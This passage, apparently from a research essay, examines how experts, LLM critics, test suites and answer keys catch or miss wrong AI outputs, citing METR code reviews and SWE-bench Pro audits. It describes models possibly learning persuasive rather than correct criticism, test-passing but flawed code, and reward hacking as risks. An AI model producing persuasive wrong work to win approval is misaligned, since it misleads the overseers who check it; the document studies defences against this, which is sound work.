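Experts are less reliable auditors than one might hope. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that a small, specialised group of evaluators relied heavily on the length and formality of a model's answers and the number of citations in them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The researchers had deliberately made some of these ratings wrong. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They changed their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where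 it was right.

At those rates, if five of 100 outputs were wrong, one expert would be expected to flag about two of them, along with nine or ten sound ones. A second expert would have to review the flags before anyone treated them as errors. But rating a teaching video is more subjective than checking a program, so experts with a clear standard of correctness may do considerably better.

### Help from model-written critiques

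Auditors can also get help from a model that points out possible faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, found that paid labellers noticed more flaws in a model's answers, in about the same time, when they could read model-written critiques. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but the labellers also found more major and critical ones. Wen and colleagues note that, unlike most work of this kind, this study tested assistance on subtle, misleading errors.

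McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained LLM critics to review code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the critics' reviews to human ones in 63% of cases, and the critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". But they sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

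McAleese and colleagues trained the critics with RLHF, so a critic could in principle learn to write criticism that is persuasive rather than correct. Human preference for a critique is therefore weaker evidence that it is correct than a reproducible bug. An auditor can guard against this by confirming each critique with a failing test or a passage in the source.

More recent evidence suggests that model reviewers can find serious faults without giving them enough weight. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had agents write research papers and get reviews from other models. These reviews raised many of the objections that human experts later made, such as that the data was hand-picked. But they listed the most damaging objections among many minor ones, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Expert auditors may therefore be most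 useful for judging which faults are fatal.

### Audits of code that passes its tests

In software, an automatic test suite provides the quick approval and an experienced reviewer can provide the audit. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares the two on a small scale. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed tests written by the projects' maintainers. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its pull requests (proposed code changes), one per task, and found none good enough to merge into the project as it stood.

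Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and one of those four had a fault in its core functionality. The other three needed better tests, documentation or formatting. METR estimated that the four would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix. The audit therefore found that the code that passed mostly worked but wasn't ready to use. Auditors need to decide before they start what the oracle reward is supposed to measure, because that determines whether such code counts as a wrong output.

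In METR's larger follow-up study, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software problems. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the pull requests that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR allowed for inconsistency among them. Their reasons ranged from poor style to failure to solve the problem. The newest model tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so the results may not hold for current models.

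METR made a large adjustment for the maintainers' inconsistency. It also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they accepted only 68%. METR then divided the models' merge rates by 68%, which raised a raw rate of 34% to 50%. With only 47 changes, the true baseline could plausibly be anywhere between about 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted rate between 42% and 62%. METR's error bars don't include this uncertainty. The adjustment is also valid only if the maintainers were as likely to reject human code as AI code for reasons unrelated to quality.

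Even so, including known good work was a valuable control, because without it a reader might have attributed every rejection to the models. METR also had the maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and they found a valid patch for only one issue. This was a small check on whether the tests were rejecting valid patches.

### An audit of AI-written research

Kirgis and colleagues audited work that no test suite could check. They took research questions from two unpublished papers and gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 six days and $3,000 of model usage to answer each question. The agents could not look up the answers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results as they would conference submissions and scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

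In one paper, the agent was supposed to develop a way to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed. It tried several internal signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. The reviewer called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Someone who had spent months on the same question could easily see how little the agent had ruled out, but a reviewer from another field might have been impressed by its hundreds of experiments.

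These experts overturned only weak evidence of success. One lenient AI reviewer had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports, but the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, and the agents abandoned attractive claims when their experiments failed. The experts complained that the writing was dense and obscure. The papers were poor research and not especially persuasive, so the experts' reviews tell us little about how experts would handle polished errors.

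The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way, which could have made them stricter. Some of the project's leaders are also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. Kirgis and colleagues disclosed both problems and released the reviews so others could check them. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failings. The sample remains tiny because each audit required days of work from people with rare knowledge.

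None of these audits compared a model before and after training on human approval. They show that quick measures can overstate quality, but not that training made the remaining errors more convincing. To test for U-Sophistry, METR's maintainers would have to review code from both versions of a model, and ordinary programmers would have to judge the same code quickly.

### Errors in the answer key

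Researchers often use a benchmark's answer key as the oracle reward to avoid the cost of an audit. But people or programs produced the key, and it can be wrong too. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended replacing that benchmark with SWE-bench Pro. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken.

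OpenAI began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks, then reviewed those tasks in two ways. In the first, investigator agents examined each task with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision, labelling 200 tasks as broken. In the second, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and this review identified 249 as broken. The engineers formed their own judgement before they read the automatic analysis. Auditors of persuasive outputs could usefully do the same by answering the question before they read the model's argument.

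Overly strict tests lower scores by rejecting correct programs, for example by requiring a detail that the instructions never mentioned, while tests with low coverage raise scores by accepting incomplete programs. Low coverage matters more for U-Sophistry because it gives a passing oracle reward to outputs that a detector should catch. The engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. Models had reached a pass rate of 80.3%, so if 30% of tasks are broken, at least 10% of all tasks must be both broken and passed.

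OpenAI reviewed only the flagged tasks in depth, so the other 445 could contain faults that the filter missed. If a tenth of them were broken, the engineers' total would rise from 34% to about 40% of the benchmark. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a full audit by one person, who judged 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That range is lower than OpenAI's estimate, but "unsolvable" excludes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

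Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. Suppose questions have two options, the key is wrong on 5% of them, and the key's errors are unrelated to the model's. If the model is right half the time, only 5% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If the model is right 95% of the time, half are. A persuasive argument for one of these wrongly marked answers would count as U-Sophistry, even though the evaluator was correct to accept it. Researchers who study a strong model should therefore audit every approved output that the key marks wrong, as well as a sample of those it marks right.

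### Combining audits with detectors

Experts can save time by auditing the outputs a detector flags, but they won't find the errors it missed that way. In the earlier base-rate example, 100 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, and the detector flagged 125 outputs, 80 of them wrong. An expert with time for 200 audits would find about 20 errors by choosing outputs at random, or about 82 by reading all the flagged outputs and 75 unflagged ones chosen at random.

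The 75 random checks add only one or two errors, but they are the only part of the audit that measures what the detector misses. Let $W_f$ be the number of errors among the flagged outputs and $N_u$ the number of unflagged outputs. If the expert finds $m$ errors in a random sample of $n_u$ unflagged outputs, the estimated total is

$$\hat W = W_f + N_u\,\frac{m}{n_u}.$$

If the sample contains two errors, the estimated total is $80 + 875 \times 2/75 \approx 103$ errors, which implies that the detector caught about 78% of them. If the sample contains no errors, the 95% upper limit is about 34 missed errors, so the detector probably caught at least 70%. A single clean sample doesn't prove that the detector misses nothing, because the sample has roughly a one-in-six chance of containing none of the 20 missed errors.

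The random sample would also expose a useless detector. If the probe that failed on Wen and colleagues' model had flagged 125 of these outputs at random, about 10% of them would have been wrong, the same share as among the unflagged outputs. An audit of only the flagged outputs would still have found about a dozen errors, so the probe might have seemed to work.

This arithmetic assumes that the expert recognises every error. If the same features mislead both the detector and the expert, the expert will find few errors in the random sample and the estimate will be too low. Developers can measure the expert's miss rate by mixing in outputs whose correctness they know. Planted errors are easy to make but may be easier to spot than natural ones, so developers would do better to use wrong outputs that earlier evaluators approved, taken from problems with a carefully checked answer key. The expert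 should not know which outputs these are, and developers should keep them out of the model's training data.
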